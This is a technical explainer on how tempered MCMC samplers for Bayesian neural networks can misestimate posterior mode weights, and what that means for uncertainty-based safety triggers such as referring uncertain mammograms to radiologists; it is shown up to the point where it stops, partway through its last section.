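# Can slowly mixing tempered MCMC be trusted for uncertainty-based safety triggers in Bayesian deep learning?

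## What are a posterior, its modes and an uncertainty-based safety trigger?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights, while the Bayesian approach keeps many, each in proportion to how plausible it is given the training data. David MacKay introduced this approach for neural network classifiers in 1992 (Baldock and Marzari, *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, 2019). When the plausible settings give different answers to the same input, their disagreement is a sign that the data don't determine the answer. Engineers can use this disagreement to trigger a safeguard, such as handing the case to a person. The safeguard depends on drawing the settings in the right proportions, which sampling algorithms can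 fail to do.

### The posterior and the predictive average

Write θ for the full list of weights and D for the training data. A prior, p(θ), expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive; the usual choice is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

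p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it means integrating over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can do for a large network. The ideal prediction for a new input x has the same difficulty, since it averages the predictions of all networks according to their posterior probability. Practitioners therefore draw S networks from the posterior and take a plain average, the form that Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, give:

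p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, θ_1) + … + p(y | x, θ_S)]

Every sampled network counts equally in this predictive average, so a region of weight space influences the result only through the number of samples that fall inside it.

### Two measures of disagreement

Uncertainty can come from the data as well as from ignorance about the weights. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguish data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which more data cannot remove, from model (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data can remove. An example of data uncertainty is that measuring a table with a ruler gives slightly different readings however often it is repeated. An example of model uncertainty is a classifier trained on one cat and a hundred dogs, which fails on many cats because it has seen too few. More cat pictures would help. Disagreement among posterior samples measures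 epistemic uncertainty.

The simpler measure is the variance of the predictions across samples, or its square root, the standard deviation. Suppose four sampled networks predict a car's stopping distance. On a familiar road they predict 19, 20, 20 and 21 metres, which have a mean of 20 and a variance of 0.5. On an unfamiliar surface they predict 10, 12, 28 and 30 metres. The mean is still 20, but the variance is 82.

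For classification the common choice is mutual information, which builds on entropy. The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is zero bits when one class has all the probability and one bit when two classes have half each. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

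If four networks classifying a photograph as cat or dog all give 50% to each class, perhaps because the photograph is too blurred to tell, the averaged prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does each individual prediction. The mutual information is the difference between the averaged prediction's entropy and the mean entropy of the individual predictions, so here it is zero. If two networks instead give 99% to cat and the other two give 99% to dog, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of one bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The mutual information is then 0.92 bits, and nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists both mutual information and the standard deviation as epistemic measures.

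Both have a limit that better sampling does not remove. Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that mutual information meaningfully measures epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood suit the problem. Networks sampled correctly from a badly specified posterior can still agree on a wrong answer.

### Drawing the samples

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalising constant is infeasible to compute. It takes a random walk through weight space, with step rules chosen so that the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the long run, a region with 30% of the posterior probability gets 30% of the steps. One simple version is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which Simeone and Romano describe as a noisy form of gradient descent. Each step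 shifts the weights by η times the gradient of the log posterior, towards higher density, and then adds Gaussian noise with variance 2η. The noise stops the walk from settling at the top of a peak. The match to the posterior becomes exact only as the number of steps grows and the step size η shrinks. The algorithm doesn't need the unknown constant p(D), which vanishes when one takes the gradient of the logarithm (Huang, 2025, *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations*).

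The guarantee applies to the long run, but real runs are finite. Mixing is how quickly the walk becomes independent of its starting point and comes to visit regions in proportion to their probability; the mixing time is the number of steps this takes. A run much shorter than the mixing time can look settled when it has explored only the area around its starting point. Sommer and Rügamer want sampling to become the standard method for Bayesian deep learning, but they concede that no one can guarantee convergence for Bayesian neural networks with a realistic amount of computation. They argue that sampling still often gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates than approximations that need less computation.

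### Why there are many modes

A mode is a region of high posterior density separated from other such regions by regions of low density. Neural networks have enormous numbers of modes, most of which are copies of others. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. With the common activation function tanh, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron also leaves the output unchanged. A layer of three tanh neurons therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings. In *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a single layer of 128 neurons has about 1.3 × 10²⁵⁴.

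These copies don't distort the predictive average. Under a prior that treats them alike, such as the usual bell curve, each copy has the same posterior probability and makes the same predictions. Wiese and colleagues prove that sampling one representative from each family of copies recovers the full predictive average, apart from a negligible set of edge cases, so a sampler loses nothing of practical value by never visiting the other copies.

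Functionally distinct modes contain networks that make different predictions on some inputs. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows grass and every photograph of a camel shows sand. Networks in one mode may tell the animals apart by shape, while networks in another rely on the background. The two modes agree on the training data and similar photographs. They disagree on a photograph of a cow standing on a beach, and a careful user would want to see that disagreement.

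The number of such modes in a real network is unclear. Wiese and colleagues think it is small, because methods that use little compute and examine only a few local regions predict well. For their experiments, they assume that there are three modes and that a new chain reaches them with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. They then calculate a budget of 1,274 independent chains for reaching all three at least once. However, reaching a mode does not show how much probability it holds.

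Network size also matters. In the experiments of *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), the sampler stayed inside distinct modes when the network was small, while in larger networks the distributions of individual weights resembled the prior. That may mean there are fewer barriers between modes, but the distribution of a single weight can look smooth even when whole networks still fall into separate groups. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes exploring several modes as a major remaining challenge. It gives a common remedy, which is to train several networks in the ordinary way and then start an independent chain from each. If the chains stay in the modes where they start, the number of samples in a mode depends on how many training runs ended there.

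### Mode weight: height times volume

The mode weight is the share of total posterior probability that lies in one mode. Because probability is density multiplied by volume, a broad, low mode can have more weight than a tall, narrow one, even if the narrow one contains the best-fitting networks.

The calculation uses the energy U(θ), the negative logarithm of the posterior density, so that high density means low energy. Near the bottom of mode k the energy is roughly a bowl. Its lowest value is U_k, and a matrix of second derivatives, H_k, describes how steeply it curves in each direction. Turning energy back into density gives a Gaussian bump of height exp(−U_k). The volume of such a bump is (2π)^(d/2) × √(1/det H_k), where d is the number of weights and det H_k, the determinant, multiplies together the curvatures along the bowl's main axes. The factor (2π)^(d/2) is the same for every mode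 and cancels, which leaves

w_k ∝ exp(−U_k) × √(1/det H_k)

with the results scaled to sum to one. Huang describes the two factors as the height and the volume of the peak. With a single weight, let mode A be twice as high as mode B but ten times as narrow. A scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and B scores 1 × 1 = 1, so A holds 17% of the probability and B 83%, although the best single network lies in A.

In many dimensions, a difference in volume between two modes can outweigh a large difference in height. If one mode is 10% narrower than the other in each of 100 directions, its volume is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1/38,000, of the other's, so its peak must be about 38,000 times as high for the two to hold equal probability.

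A mode's height is just as sensitive, because it depends exponentially on the energy. *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling* (Egéa, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with two modes. As the distribution sharpens, their widths become equal and their energies end up 4 units apart, which gives them weights of 98.2% and 1.8%. In a network, the energy adds up over all the training examples, so with 50,000 examples an average difference of 0.0001 per example makes a gap of 5 units, or a factor of about 150 in height.

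Egéa and colleagues also prove that a mixture of Gaussians with these mode weights approaches the true posterior as the data grow or the noise shrinks, with an error that falls like one over the square root of the data size. Their proof requires a finite number of well-separated modes, each curving upwards in every direction. In large networks, the parameters can often move a long way in some directions with almost no effect on the fit. A bowl describes such modes poorly, so the formula is more useful for explaining what a mode's weight depends on than for computing it.

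MCMC instead estimates a mode's weight by the fraction of its steps that fall in that mode. This estimate becomes accurate only after the chain has crossed between modes many times.

### Two meanings of temperature

An MCMC chain rarely crosses between two modes when the posterior density between them is very low. The usual remedy borrows the idea of temperature from physics. Raising the density to a power β, called the inverse temperature, flattens it when β is below 1 and sharpens it when β is above 1. Researchers do this for two unrelated purposes.

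Tempering uses flattened versions of the posterior, with β below 1, to help the sampler move. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) outlines parallel tempering, in which several chains run at different temperatures and swap states. Only the chain at β = 1 supplies samples of the posterior, so the target stays the same.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) defines a cold posterior by a temperature T = 1/β below 1, which intentionally changes the target distribution by sharpening it. Researchers use cold posteriors because they often predict better than the true posterior, though the reason is still disputed. The drawback, according to *Priors Matter* (2025), is "deliberately underestimating uncertainty".

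Changing β also changes the mode weights. In the bowl approximation, β multiplies every energy gap but doesn't change the ratio of volumes. In Egéa and colleagues' example, the mode with 1.8% of the weight would have 40% at β = 0.1 and 0.03% at β = 2.

The terms "cold" and "tempering" can each mean two things. The "cold chain" of parallel tempering runs at β = 1 and samples the ordinary posterior, not a cold one. Some authors also use "tempering" for changing the target by applying the temperature to the likelihood alone. Baldock and Marzari used temperature both to speed up sampling and to change the target, on small networks that classify handwritten digits. They ran up to 112 samplers between T = 0.01 and T = 100, exchanging weights so that the hot samplers sped up the cooler ones, and then looked for the temperature with the lowest test error.

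### Safety triggers

A safety trigger consists of a score, a threshold and a response for when the score passes the threshold. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that applied such a trigger to 41,469 past breast cancer screening exams. For each exam, an AI model produced a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score, the entropy of its average prediction for the most suspicious region. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. If the uncertainty score was low, the AI's decision stood; otherwise two radiologists read the exam. The AI alone would have decided 38% of cases, and the detection rate was 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 when radiologists read everything. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had proposed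 the same division of labour, which they called decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*.

In the Dutch study, the AI would have failed to recall two women with invasive cancers, but their uncertainty scores were 0.86 and 0.98, so the rule sent both exams to radiologists. A third woman had an early-stage cancer and a score of 0.57, which the rule classed as certain. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the combined system would have missed.

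The entropy of the average prediction combines noise in the data with uncertainty about which network is right. A trigger on a Bayesian neural network can instead use only the disagreement between sampled networks, measured by the variance or the mutual information. Its score then depends on how many samples come from each functionally distinct mode. If nearly all the samples are networks that recognise cows by their background, they will disagree little about the cow on the beach, and the score will be low. If half the samples come from a mode with negligible posterior probability, the trigger may fire unnecessarily. Some errors in the score are harmless because it stays on the correct side of the threshold, so we need to know whether the trigger still fires when it should if the mode weights are wrong.

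## How does tempering help a sampler cross between modes, and when does it fail?

A sampler must cross between modes many times to estimate their weights accurately, and tempering helps it do so. Tempering works well when the modes have the same shape. When one mode is narrower than the other, the sampler can miss the narrow one for an impractically long time, even if it holds half of the posterior probability.

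### Parallel tempering

In parallel tempering, chains at different temperatures swap states. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) traces the method to Swendsen and Wang in 1986 and Geyer in 1991.

Flattening the posterior in the hotter chains lowers the barrier between modes. At inverse temperature β, the density is proportional to exp(−βU(θ)), where U is the energy. Suppose the energy at the lowest pass between two modes is 50 units higher than at the mode where the chain starts. At β = 1, the density at the pass is 2 × 10⁻²² times the density at that mode, so the chain practically never gets there. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 0.7%, and a chain can reach the pass in a reasonable time.

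*Improved Bound for Mixing Time of Parallel Tempering* (Lee and Shen, 2023) gives pseudocode for the algorithm, which repeats two moves. In one, every chain takes a local step. The simplest is the Metropolis step, which proposes a random nearby setting of the weights and accepts it with probability min{1, new density / old density}. If the proposal is rejected, the chain stays where it is.

In the other move, neighbouring chains try to swap their states. Let the colder chain have inverse temperature β_c and state θ_c, and the hotter chain β_h and θ_h. They swap with probability

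min{1, exp[(β_c − β_h) × (U(θ_c) − U(θ_h))]}

If the hotter chain has the state with lower energy, the exponent is positive and the swap always happens. If it has the state with higher energy, the swap happens only some of the time. For example, with β_c = 1, β_h = 0.8 and energies of 100 in the colder chain and 103 in the hotter one, the swap probability is exp(−0.6), or 55%. This rule leaves the target distribution of every chain unchanged. A state that crosses the barrier in a hot chain can then reach the chain at β = 1 through a series of swaps.

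Bhatnagar and Randall (2015), in *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models*, point out that the normalising constants cancel in this formula, which makes swaps easy to compute. But for a neural network, computing the exact energy requires a pass through the whole training set. Samplers that estimate the energy from small batches make noisy swaps, which add error.

Neighbouring temperatures also have to be close together, and the required spacing shrinks as the network grows. In a Gaussian mode with d weights, the energy of a typical state is d/(2β) above the minimum, with a standard deviation of √(d/2)/β. With a million weights, a chain at β = 1 has an energy about 500,000 above the minimum, give or take 700, while a chain at β = 0.9 is about 556,000 above it. A swap between two such states would be accepted with probability about exp(−5,556).

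Zhou (2025), in *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition*, proves that it is enough for each β to exceed the one below it by a fraction proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. Zhou also constructs examples in which a much wider spacing fails. For a million weights, the fraction is at most 0.1%, so covering the range from β = 0.1 to β = 1 takes about 2,300 temperatures. In parallel tempering, each temperature would need its own copy of the network. If the curvature of a mode varies a hundredfold between directions, Zhou's formula requires a hundred times as many temperatures.

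### Simulated tempering

Simulated tempering uses a single chain that changes its temperature as it goes. Its state is a pair (θ, k), where k says which inverse temperature β_k is in use. Some steps move θ at a fixed temperature. Others keep θ and propose a new temperature level j, with acceptance probability

min{1, [exp(−β_j U(θ)) / Z_j] / [exp(−β_k U(θ)) / Z_k]}

Here Z_k is the normalising constant at level k, the integral of exp(−β_k U) over all weight values. It doesn't cancel, because the chain compares the same state under two different distributions. Without the constants, the chain would spend time at each temperature in proportion to Z. For a Gaussian mode in 20 dimensions whose lowest energy is zero, Z is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 1. The chain would then spend nearly all its time at β = 0.5, but only the steps at β = 1 give samples from the posterior.

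Ge, Lee and Risteski (2017), in *Beyond Log-concavity*, estimate the constants one temperature at a time, starting from the hottest. Once the chain samples well at level k, the estimate for the next level is

Z_(k+1) ≈ Z_k × average of exp(−(β_(k+1) − β_k) U(θ))

with the average taken over the samples at level k. Estimates within a constant factor of the truth are good enough. An error changes how long the chain spends at each temperature, but it doesn't change the distribution that the chain samples at β = 1.

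Bhatnagar and Randall cite a proof by Zheng that if parallel tempering mixes quickly, simulated tempering with the same distributions does too. It is not known whether the converse holds.

### The spectral gap

The usual measure of a chain's speed is its spectral gap. Let θ be a draw from the target distribution and θ′ the state one step later. For any function f of the state, compare how much f changes in a step with how much it varies overall:

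Gap = smallest value over all f of ½ E[(f(θ′) − f(θ))²] / Var[f(θ)]

A small gap means that some property of the state changes very slowly. For a posterior with several modes, that property is usually which mode the chain is in.

For example, suppose a chain has two states, A and B, each standing for a mode. At each step, it moves from A to B with probability a and from B to A with probability b. For a function f that is 1 in A and 0 in B, the formula gives a gap of a + b. If both probabilities are one in a million, the gap is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

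The distance between the chain's distribution after n steps and the target shrinks at least as fast as a constant times exp(−n × Gap). The measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For chains with finitely many states, Bhatnagar and Randall quote limits on both sides of the mixing time τ(ε), the number of steps needed to bring this distance below ε:

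(1/Gap − 1) × ln(1/(2ε)) ≤ τ(ε) ≤ (1/Gap) × ln(1/(p_min ε))

where p_min is the probability of the least likely state. In the example with two modes, coming within 1% of the right distribution takes between 1.96 and 2.65 million steps.

*Conditions for Rapid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering on Multimodal Distributions* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) defines mixing as rapid if the gap shrinks no faster than polynomially in the problem size d, for example as 1/d³, and torpid if it shrinks exponentially, for example as 2⁻ᵈ. Faster computers can eventually make up for a polynomial slowdown, but an exponential one soon becomes too large for any computer to offset.

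### How a narrow mode disappears

Take two well-separated Gaussian modes in d dimensions, with widths (standard deviations) σ₁ and σ₂ and mode weights w₁ and w₂. The density in mode i is

w_i × (2πσ_i²)^(−d/2) × exp(−|θ − μ_i|² / (2σ_i²))

where μ_i is the centre. Raising it to the power β gives another Gaussian bump, with width σ_i/√β. The integral of the exponential part is (2πσ_i²/β)^(d/2), and multiplying by the prefactor, also raised to the power β, gives the total

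w_i^β × (2πσ_i²)^(d(1−β)/2) × β^(−d/2)

The last factor and the powers of 2π are the same for both modes, so the ratio of the mode weights at inverse temperature β is

(w₁/w₂)^β × (σ₁/σ₂)^(d(1−β))

Suppose the two modes have equal weights at β = 1, mode 1 is twice as wide as mode 2, and d = 20. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the narrow mode holds only about 0.1% of the flattened distribution, although it holds half of the posterior probability. At β = 0.25 the ratio is 2¹⁵, and the narrow mode's share is 0.003%.

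This happens because tempering changes the modes' relative heights but not their relative volumes. The narrow peak has about a millionth of the wide one's volume and makes up for it by being a million times as high. At β = 0.5, it is only about a thousand times as high (the square root of a million), but it still has a millionth of the volume.

The table gives the ratio at β = 0.5 for two modes with equal weights at β = 1.

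| Dimensions d | Wide mode 2 times as wide | Wide mode 1% wider |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 145 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁵⁰⁵ | 4 × 10²¹ |

In 20 dimensions, a hot chain can still find the narrow mode if the user waits long enough, but in 100 dimensions with a twofold difference in width, the wait is impractically long. Avoiding the hottest temperatures doesn't solve the problem, because chains near β = 1 preserve the narrow mode's share of the probability but can't cross the barrier. Crossings in the two directions balance in the long run, so a cold chain that starts in the narrow mode is also slow to leave it.

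The formula holds only while the modes stay separated. As β falls, both modes widen by a factor of 1/√β until they merge, and neither has a well-defined share of the probability. The sampler is still unlikely to reach the narrow mode when the merged distribution cools again, because nearly all of the probability lies where the wide mode will form.

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, avoid the ambiguity by cutting the space in two with a flat boundary and keeping one Gaussian on each side. The ratio then has an extra factor that is always between ½ and 2. In their example with 35 dimensions and widths of 6 and 5, the formula gives the narrower mode 51% of the probability at β = 1 and 4% at β = 0.5.

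### Conditions for rapid and torpid mixing

Woodard and colleagues prove that tempering mixes rapidly if four things are true. Each chain has to mix rapidly inside any single mode, and the hottest chain has to move rapidly among the modes. The overlap between distributions at neighbouring temperatures may shrink only polynomially as the problem grows. The same limit applies to the loss of probability that any mode suffers between β = 1 and the hottest chain. Their lower bound for parallel tempering combines these quantities:

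Gap ≥ [γ^(J+3) × δ² / (2¹² (N+1)⁴ J³)] × G_hot × G_local

Here J is the number of modes, N + 1 is the number of temperatures, and δ is the overlap between neighbouring temperatures. G_hot is the gap for the hottest chain's moves among modes, and G_local is the smallest gap inside any mode at any temperature. The factor γ measures how much of its probability a mode keeps as the temperature rises. If each mode's share of the probability only rises or only falls with temperature, γ is the smallest ratio of a mode's share in the hottest chain to its share at β = 1. The bound is loose. With two modes, ten temperatures and the best possible values for everything else, it guarantees a gap of only 3 × 10⁻⁹.

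If the modes have equal widths, γ is not a problem, even when their weights are very unequal. The factor (σ₁/σ₂)^(d(1−β)) is then 1, so flattening only brings the weights closer together, as in Egéa and colleagues' example. Woodard and colleagues prove rapid mixing for two Gaussians of equal width, using a number of temperatures proportional to d.

In neural networks, tempering most easily moves a sampler between the renumbered copies of a mode, because they have exactly the same shape. But these copies also make the same predictions, so moving between them adds no new ones. Modes that make different predictions need not have the same shape, so moving between them can be harder.

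The conditions for torpid mixing use two quantities. The persistence of a mode at inverse temperature β is its share of the probability at β divided by its share at β = 1, or 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. The conductance of a mode is the probability per step of leaving it from inside plus the probability per step of entering it from outside. For parallel tempering, Woodard and colleagues prove that

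Gap ≤ 12 × largest value over all β of (persistence × conductance)

whatever temperatures the user chooses. Tempering therefore needs some temperature at which the mode still holds a fair share of the probability and the chain can also get in and out of it. In the case of equal weights and a twofold difference in width, the persistence at β ≤ 0.5 is at most 2/2⁵⁰ in 100 dimensions. Conductance never exceeds 2, so the hot chains contribute at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the bound. If the colder chains cross even more rarely, the sampler needs at least 10¹³ steps.

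Their proof for two Gaussians of unequal width follows this pattern. The narrow mode's persistence is exponentially small in d when β < 0.5, and its conductance is exponentially small in d when β > 0.5, so mixing is torpid for any number and choice of temperatures. A more general version requires low persistence only in a band of intermediate temperatures, because swaps that jump over the band almost never succeed and states therefore have to pass through it on their way from hot to cold.

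High swap rates don't rule out this failure. Neighbouring chains can exchange states freely, and states can make many round trips between the hottest and coldest chains, while every chain stays in the wide mode. Woodard and colleagues doubt that a different algorithm would do better, because they suspect that finding very narrow peaks at unknown places is NP-complete, which would make it one of a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

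Starting many separate chains at random can also miss a mode. Ge and colleagues describe a mixture of d + 1 Gaussians, with d centres at the corners of a simplex (a triangle generalised to higher dimensions) and one in the middle. A search that follows the gradient would find the middle one only if it started extremely close to it, which is unlikely when d is large.

### When tempering makes matters worse

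Adding temperatures can slow a sampler by more than a polynomial factor, even though the chain at β = 1 still runs as before. Bhatnagar and Randall prove this, contrary to the usual assumption, using the Potts model, a standard model of magnetism. It has n particles, each in one of three colours, and the energy is lower when more pairs share a colour. At a critical temperature there are four modes. One is disordered, with a third of the particles in each colour, and each of the other three has two thirds of the particles in a single colour.

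As the temperature rises above the critical value, the disordered mode grows and the ordered ones shrink, but the configurations between them remain exponentially rare. Bhatnagar and Randall prove that, under any temperature schedule, both forms of tempering need at least exp(cn) steps to sample at the critical temperature, for some constant c > 0. Woodard and colleagues attribute this to low persistence. An ordered mode contains far fewer configurations than the disordered one, and it loses its share of the probability as the temperature rises, just as a narrow Gaussian does.

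Bhatnagar and Randall then restrict the model to configurations in which the first colour is at least as common as the second and the second at least as common as the third, which leaves one ordered mode. They find a temperature at which an ordinary Metropolis chain needs at most exp(c′n) steps to mix and the tempering chain needs at least exp(cn), with c larger than c′. Tempering is therefore slower by a factor that grows exponentially with n. The ordinary chain may still be slow, because the upper bound on its mixing time is also exponential.

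In the same paper, Bhatnagar and Randall give a remedy for a simpler two-colour model, the Ising model with an external field. They multiply each intermediate distribution by a factor that partly offsets the number of configurations with a given colour count. This weakens the effect of volume along with the effect of energy, and tempering then mixes in polynomial time. The factor is easy to compute for coloured particles, whose configurations can be counted with simple algebra, but for a neural network it would require the volumes of modes that the sampler has not yet found.

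### Results in tempering's favour

Ge and colleagues prove that simulated tempering can sample from a mixture of equal-width Gaussians in time polynomial in the dimension, the distance of the centres from the origin, and the inverses of the smallest mode weight, the width and the permitted error. The algorithm uses only the energy and its gradient, which it can evaluate at any point, without being given the number of centres or their locations. The
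 guarantee also holds if the true density differs from such a mixture by a factor of at most exp(Δ) and the gradients and curvatures are also close, but the running time then grows by a factor polynomial in exp(Δ).

Polynomial time can still be very long. The number of tempering steps in their proof grows with the fourth power of the dimension and the inverse fourth power of the smallest mode's probability. A network with a million parameters therefore contributes a factor of 10²⁴, and a mode with 1% of the probability another 10⁸. The proof gives an upper bound, so an actual run may need far fewer steps.

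Later work improved the bounds but kept a condition on the modes' shapes or weights. Zhou allows any log-concave bump, meaning one whose energy curves upwards everywhere, instead of only Gaussians, but all the bumps must be shifted copies of each other. With random-walk Metropolis steps, the number of iterations then grows roughly as d². Lee and Shen remove the exponential dependence on the number of modes from the bound for parallel tempering. They replace Woodard and colleagues' γ^(J+3) with γ raised to a power that grows only with the logarithm of the number of temperatures. If γ is 10⁻¹⁵, however, the bound is useless with either exponent. Unequal widths can also slow the sampler itself, and Ge and colleagues note that even a factor of 2 between the variances can make simulated tempering take exponential time.

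Son (2026), in *Rapid Convergence of Tempering Chains to Multimodal Gibbs Measures*, allows modes of different shapes. His main theorem concerns an energy U with two wells on a torus, a bounded space whose opposite edges join up. The target distribution is proportional to exp(−U/ε) at a low temperature ε. As the temperature falls, the spectral gap of an ordinary Langevin chain shrinks like exp(−1/ε), up to constants. Son proves that the gap shrinks no faster than ε¹¹ for parallel tempering and ε¹² for simulated tempering. Neither method requires knowing the locations or depths of the wells.

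This doesn't contradict the torpid mixing of unequal Gaussians, because Son holds the dimension fixed and lowers the temperature, while Woodard and colleagues let the dimension grow. Son also assumes that each well keeps at least a fixed share of the probability at every temperature in use. In the simplest case, the wells have equal depth, so tempering has no height difference to flatten, and the ratio of mode weights stays close to the ratio of volumes at all low temperatures. A narrow well of equal depth has a small share from the start, about one in a million for a twofold difference in width in 20 dimensions, and doesn't lose that share as the chain heats up.

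### What Son's theorem would mean for a deep network

Son's condition on the share of each well is hard to meet in a network with many weights. For modes that are wider in some directions and narrower in others, let V₁ and V₂ be their volumes. The ratio of mode weights at inverse temperature β becomes

(w₁/w₂)^β × (V₁/V₂)^(1−β)

Suppose two modes of a network with a million weights are equally probable at β = 1. The ratio of their probabilities at β = 0.5 stays below 1,000 only if their volumes differ by less than a factor of a million, so their average widths per direction can differ by only about 0.001%.

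In a real network, the dimension that matters may be much smaller than the number of weights. Differences in width can cancel when one mode is wider in some directions and the other is wider in others. In directions that the data hardly constrain, the prior sets the width, so it is the same in every mode. But 20 directions with a twofold difference are enough to produce the ratio of 1,024, and they can be hard to find among a million others.

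Son's bound also falls steeply as the smallest share shrinks. It contains the factor exp(−C/s), where s is the smallest share that any well holds at any temperature in use and C is a constant that depends on the energy. With s = 1/1,025, this factor is exp(−1,025 × C).

The bound also depends exponentially on the range of the energy. For a classifier with ten classes and 50,000 training examples, if the energy is divided by the number of examples, the posterior is the distribution at temperature ε = 1/50,000. A network that guesses uniformly has an energy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 per example, and one that fits the data well has an energy near zero, so the range is at least about 2.3. Son's bound contains the factor exp(−2 × range / ε₀), where ε₀ is the temperature of the hottest chain. If that chain is ten times as hot as the posterior, the factor is at most about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

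Raising ε₀ to about 1, a temperature 50,000 times that of the posterior, relaxes the condition on the energy and raises the factor to a harmless 0.01. But the theorem then requires at least 50,000 chains, and every well must keep its share of the probability over a much wider range of temperatures. Even if the conditions on the energy and the shares were both met, the bound on the gap would still be proportional to ε¹¹, or 2 × 10⁻⁵², and the guaranteed mixing time would be on the order of 10⁵¹ steps before any other constants.

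Son writes that the argument extends to more than two wells, as long as each holds a non-negligible share of the probability. But a layer of 128 tanh neurons has roughly 10²⁵⁴ equivalent copies of each mode, so each copy's share is negligible unless one first merges the copies. The theorem also requires a smooth energy whose curvature is non-zero in every direction at each minimum and saddle. Networks with the common ReLU activation don't have a smooth energy, because ReLU has a kink at zero, and large networks tend to have many directions in which the curvature is almost zero.

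All these figures are guarantees for the worst case under the assumptions, and tempering on a real network may mix much faster. But the theorem doesn't show that it will, so a user who wants to rely on the mode weights has to look for evidence of faster mixing in the sampler's behaviour.

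## What does a slowly mixing sampler get wrong about mode weights?

A sampler that rarely crosses between modes can get their weights wrong in two ways. An exact sampler, such as parallel tempering with exact energies, would find the right weights if it ran forever, but a finite run may contain too few crossings to estimate them well. An approximate sampler skips some of the computation that keeps the target distribution correct, so its estimates can converge to wrong values however long it runs. Tempering methods for deep networks take such shortcuts to save time and may still cross rarely, so both errors can occur in the same run.

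### The error of a finite run

Suppose modes A and B each hold half of the posterior probability, and the chain switches modes with probability 0.001 at each step. In a run of 10,000 steps, the chain switches modes about 10 times. The estimate of A's weight is the fraction of steps the chain spends in A.

Consecutive steps nearly always fall in the same mode, so 10,000 steps carry much less information than 10,000 independent draws. Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, gives the variance of an average over a long run of n steps:

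Var(average) ≈ (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)]

Here γ₀ is the variance of a single draw, and γ_k is the covariance between values k steps apart. In the example, γ₀ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each further step multiplies the covariance by 1 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.998. Summing the series gives

Var(average) ≈ (0.25/n) × (1 + 0.998)/(1 − 0.998) = 0.25 × 999/n

The factor 999 is the integrated autocorrelation time, the number of steps equivalent to one independent draw. A run of 10,000 steps is therefore equivalent to about 10 independent draws, and its estimate of the mode weight has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 999/10,000), or about 0.16. An estimate of 0.35 or 0.65 would be unremarkable, although the true weight is 0.5.

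For runs that are not long compared with 999 steps, the exact values in the table are more useful. They are for a chain that starts in A. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and 0.5.

| Steps | Expected crossings | Chance of no crossing | Average estimate for A | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 91% | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.72 | 0.38 |
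| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 100 | negligible | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | negligible | 0.50 | 0.016 |

Once the chain has crossed many times, the error shrinks with the square root of the run length, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps. Fang, Cao and Skeel (2017), in *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size*, turn this into a rule for the length of a run. To get the share of every region right to within a tolerance t, with 95% confidence, a run needs at least

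n ≥ τ_max / t²

steps, where τ_max is the longest integrated autocorrelation time of any function of the state. With τ_max = 999, a tolerance of 0.05 takes about 400,000 steps and a tolerance of 0.01 about 10 million.

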